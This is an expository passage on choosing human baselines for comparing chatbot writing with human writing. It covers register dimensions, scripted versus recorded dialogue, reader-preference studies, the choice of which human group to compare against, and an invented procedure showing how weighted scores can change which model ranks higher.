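Biber's dimensions cannot fully settle what a model's replies should be compared with, because they record which features occur together in human texts. Berber Sardinha proposes deriving one set of dimensions from machine-written texts and another from human texts in the same way, then comparing the two sets. The two studies in Berber Sardinha's article carry out only part of this proposal. The textbook study scored ChatGPT's texts on a dimension derived from the human texts alone. The other, by Delfino and Berber Sardinha, derived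 its dimensions from a pool of 2,000 song lyrics by humans and 2,000 by ChatGPT, Gemini and two versions of Llama 2.

The lyrics study counted words instead of grammatical features, so its dimensions reflect themes. The main dimension runs from words such as "warrior", "storyteller" and "empower" at one end to words such as "sweetheart" and "loneliness" at the other. On this dimension, Gemini's rap lyrics averaged 85.3, ChatGPT's averaged 25.8, and human rap averaged about a twentieth of Gemini's score.

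Delfino's earlier analysis of human pop songs found four dimensions, concerning hedonism, relationships, spirituality and romantic ideals. A scale based on human songs alone would therefore probably have missed empowerment, the most conspicuous theme of the machine lyrics. Researchers could apply the same method to the grammar of chatbot replies. If grammatical features co-occurred in the replies in ways not found in any human register, that would be good evidence that the register is new in its language as well as its situation.

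### Scripts and real talk

When a user asks for a conversation between two friends, the model writes both parts, with no real speakers listening, interrupting or thinking of answers. The result should therefore be compared with dialogue written by scriptwriters or novelists, which also differs from recorded talk.

Invented talk tends to be tidier than real conversation, whether a person or a model invents it. *Modeling turn-taking with distant viewing* (2026) examines edited television and podcasts from NotebookLM, a Google tool that turns documents into spoken discussions. Both contain almost none of the overlapping speech that is common in real conversation. Berber Sardinha cites a 2004 study by Gilmore that found similar faults in the dialogues of language textbooks, where speakers take neat turns and never hesitate.

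Models can add some of the missing untidiness on request. *DuplexGen* (2026) used a model to rewrite text dialogues in a spoken style, then compared the users' lines with Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls. Fillers were about as common as in the calls, but repetitions were rarer. In a real call, repeating a word can give the speaker time to plan. A model writing a script doesn't need that time, so it repeats words only to imitate speech.

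*A Linguistic Comparison between Human and ChatGPT-Generated Conversations* (2024) also found that ChatGPT's dialogues had a more positive tone than human ones (65.7 against 54.4), less conflict, and a lower score on a measure of authenticity (52.5 against 64.0). Scripting is unlikely to explain all of the gap, since a novelist would probably not have made everyone so agreeable.

Nieth and colleagues found the largest distances in conversation, where they compared models' scripts with recordings. To find out how much of that distance comes from the task, a researcher could give human writers the same descriptions of speakers and settings and measure how far their scripts are from the recordings.

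Recorded talk is a better comparison for a voice assistant that speaks with a user in real time, but even then, sounding like it may be the wrong aim. DuplexGen keeps fillers and repetitions rare in the assistant's lines so that the assistant delivers information clearly.

### Likeness or usefulness?

We can judge a reply by how well its language fits what people write in that register, or by whether it serves its reader, regardless of what a person would have written. Nieth and colleagues define human-likeness in the first way, and predict that a text outside the human pattern "will be perceived as unnatural".

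One argument for judging a model's replies by their likeness to human writing is that people who have written in a situation for years have usually found forms that work in it. Measuring likeness also lets researchers compare thousands of texts without recruiting readers, and it can reveal faults that no single reader would notice, such as a thousand replies that all sound the same.

The argument for judging a model's replies by their usefulness, rather than by their similarity to human writing, is that people often write badly. If a model perfectly matched the average insurance letter, its letters would be just as hard to understand. Some replies that would be true from a person are also false from a model. Cheng and colleagues describe a user who asked "how old are you?" and preferred a reply explaining that it came from an AI to one that claimed to be 30.

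In five collections of people's choices between replies, the preferred replies also had a less human tone on average. The largest gap, in a collection covering 75 countries, was only about 4%. Greetings seemed to be an exception, but the difference there could have been due to chance.

Cheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model to sound less human and asked people to compare its replies with the original model's. People preferred the new replies 40% of the time and the old ones 36%, which is no clear difference. Those who preferred the new replies called them clearer and less wordy, or objected to a machine apologising as if it had feelings. Others found the original friendlier.

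Users in these results may just prefer a chatbot that writes like a reference book to one that writes like a friend. People write in both registers, and encyclopedia entries would also score low on this measure, so the results don't show that users dislike language that people would write.

*Chatbots language design* (Chaves, Egbert and colleagues, 2021) supports the idea that people have expectations about a chatbot's register. The researchers rewrote answers from real conversations about tourism, changing the linguistic features but keeping the information. Participants then chose between versions for appropriateness, credibility and overall experience. Register predicted their choices better than differences between participants or between the people who wrote the answers. The study covers one subject and predates current models, but it suggests that human registers are a useful guide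 to what users will accept.

Human replies are an unreliable guide when a model copies a group's own way of speaking. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), speakers of African American English preferred a model that answered in Standard American English and relied on it more, mainly because the model's African American English did not sound natural or respectful. A model that used the variety better might get a different response, though some users may still object to a machine claiming an identity it doesn't have.

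### What readers prefer, and which readers

Readers often like texts that differ measurably from human ones. In *Bot or not*, 1,498 adults each read one story, written by a person or by AI, and rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing. In the published version, with 1,682 readers, the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). But readers in the earlier version gave higher ratings when they believed that a person had written the story, so a study that tells readers who wrote a text measures their attitudes to AI along with the writing.

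Trained and general readers judge AI writing differently. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared passages by people and models. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, while the others tended to think the AI passages were better written. But the general readers hardly agreed among themselves, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers.

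In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted models. That figure fell to about 38% when the models were trained further on a particular author's books. The researchers suspect that the extra training removed the clichés and ornate phrasing by which the experts had recognised machine text. If so, the experts objected to some of the same habits that linguists count.

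*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) explains such conflicts by treating each reader's verdict as a weighted sum of a text's features, with weights that vary by reader. On this account, "readers prefer AI stories" is incomplete in the same way as "models write like people", because neither claim specifies which people.

In factual registers, readers may not notice differences that a program detects easily. In *Confidence without consensus?*, eight urologists read 60 abstracts, 15 by the original researchers and 45 by GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They correctly identified the AI abstracts 49.3% of the time and the human ones 62.4% of the time. They took Claude's abstracts for human work in 60% of cases, almost as often as the real ones. By contrast, Nieth and colleagues' classifier was 95% accurate on paper introductions, though the AI-written ones came from older models.

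In *Perceived quality of AI-generated and human-written news*, 140 journalism students in China and Vietnam rated the AI news higher for readability, coverage and headline relevance, and about equal for accuracy. But students usually cannot tell whether a report is accurate just by reading it, so someone has to check the facts separately.

The right comparison depends on what the text is for. If a model writes a letter that someone will sign, or invents dialogue meant to represent how people talk, part of its job is to resemble human texts. If it answers a user's question, the user's understanding matters more than that resemblance. Comparison with human texts can still reveal habits to investigate, but a difference is not automatically a fault.

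### Which humans?

Anyone comparing a model's replies with human writing has to choose whose writing to use. Colando and colleagues studied 1,619 statistics reports by students and 278 published articles by experts. They trained a classifier on 66 grammatical features to distinguish student reports written before ChatGPT, expert articles and machine texts. It was right 99.5% of the time, though the three groups also had different tasks.

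The students used more first-person pronouns, contractions and phrases like "there are 47 observations", while the experts used more passives and more sentences built around "be", as in "the distribution is skewed". A model that wrote like the experts would not write like the students, so a teacher might be wrong to judge it before deciding which group it should resemble. The expert sample also reflected the researchers' choices, since they removed sections with a lot of mathematics and included a magazine for general readers.

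Even within one group, the writing varies across a report. The program compared each fifth of a report with whole student reports from before ChatGPT. On average, it gave the middle fifth a 97.2% probability of belonging with those reports, but the opening fifth only 32.6%. Student introductions resemble expert writing more than the rest of the report does, so a model's introductions should be compared with other introductions.

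The date of the human texts also matters. From 2024 on, student reports moved towards a mixture of machine and expert style. Yet passives and the verb "be", two of the clearest features of expert writing, became rarer, while verbs that models favour became more common. "Enhance" rose from 14 occurrences to 122, and "underscore", which no student had used before ChatGPT, appeared 35 times. If a researcher used the 2025 reports to represent students, models would look more human because students had begun to write like them.

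### A procedure

Suppose, as an invented example, that a town council wants a model for two jobs, answering residents' emails about road closures and writing closure notices for its website. It could compare models with its staff as follows:

1. Name each register narrowly. "Council email" mixes invoices, complaints and internal messages, while "reply to a resident about a closure" does not.
2. Describe the situation of the staff and of the model. If the staff can look up the engineer's report, the model needs it too.
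3. Choose human texts from before ChatGPT's release, and decide whose. Replies by all staff show what is typical, while replies that residents found clear set a higher standard.
4. Write one prompt for each human text, with the facts that its author had, and give every model the same prompts.
5. Split the human texts at random into two sets and use the distance between them as a baseline.
6. Ask residents to judge a sample without telling them who wrote it, and test whether they understood it, for example by asking when the road will reopen.
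7. Report each register separately, including how much the texts vary.
8. State the weights behind any overall score.

The weight given to each part of a test can decide which model scores higher. RewardBench, a standard set of tests, has four parts, and chat makes up a quarter of the overall score. Cheng and colleagues' less human-sounding model improved on the other three parts but did worse on chat, where the answers marked as better tended to have a more human tone. In one example, the answer marked as better opened with "Sure, I can help with that!" while the other went straight to the answer. If chat had counted for more, the model's overall score could have fallen instead of rising.

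The same can happen to the council. The invented figures below show each model's average distance from the staff's texts, in standard deviations of the human texts, so a lower number means a closer match.

| | Replies to residents | Closure notices | Overall, equal weights | Overall, 80% replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Model Q | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The overall score is the sum of the two distances, each weighted by its share of the work. With 80% replies, Model P scores 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42 and Model Q scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, so P is closer to the staff. Q is closer when the two jobs count equally. The scores are equal when replies make up 62.5% of the work, so the council needs to know how many emails and notices it writes before using the overall score to choose a model.
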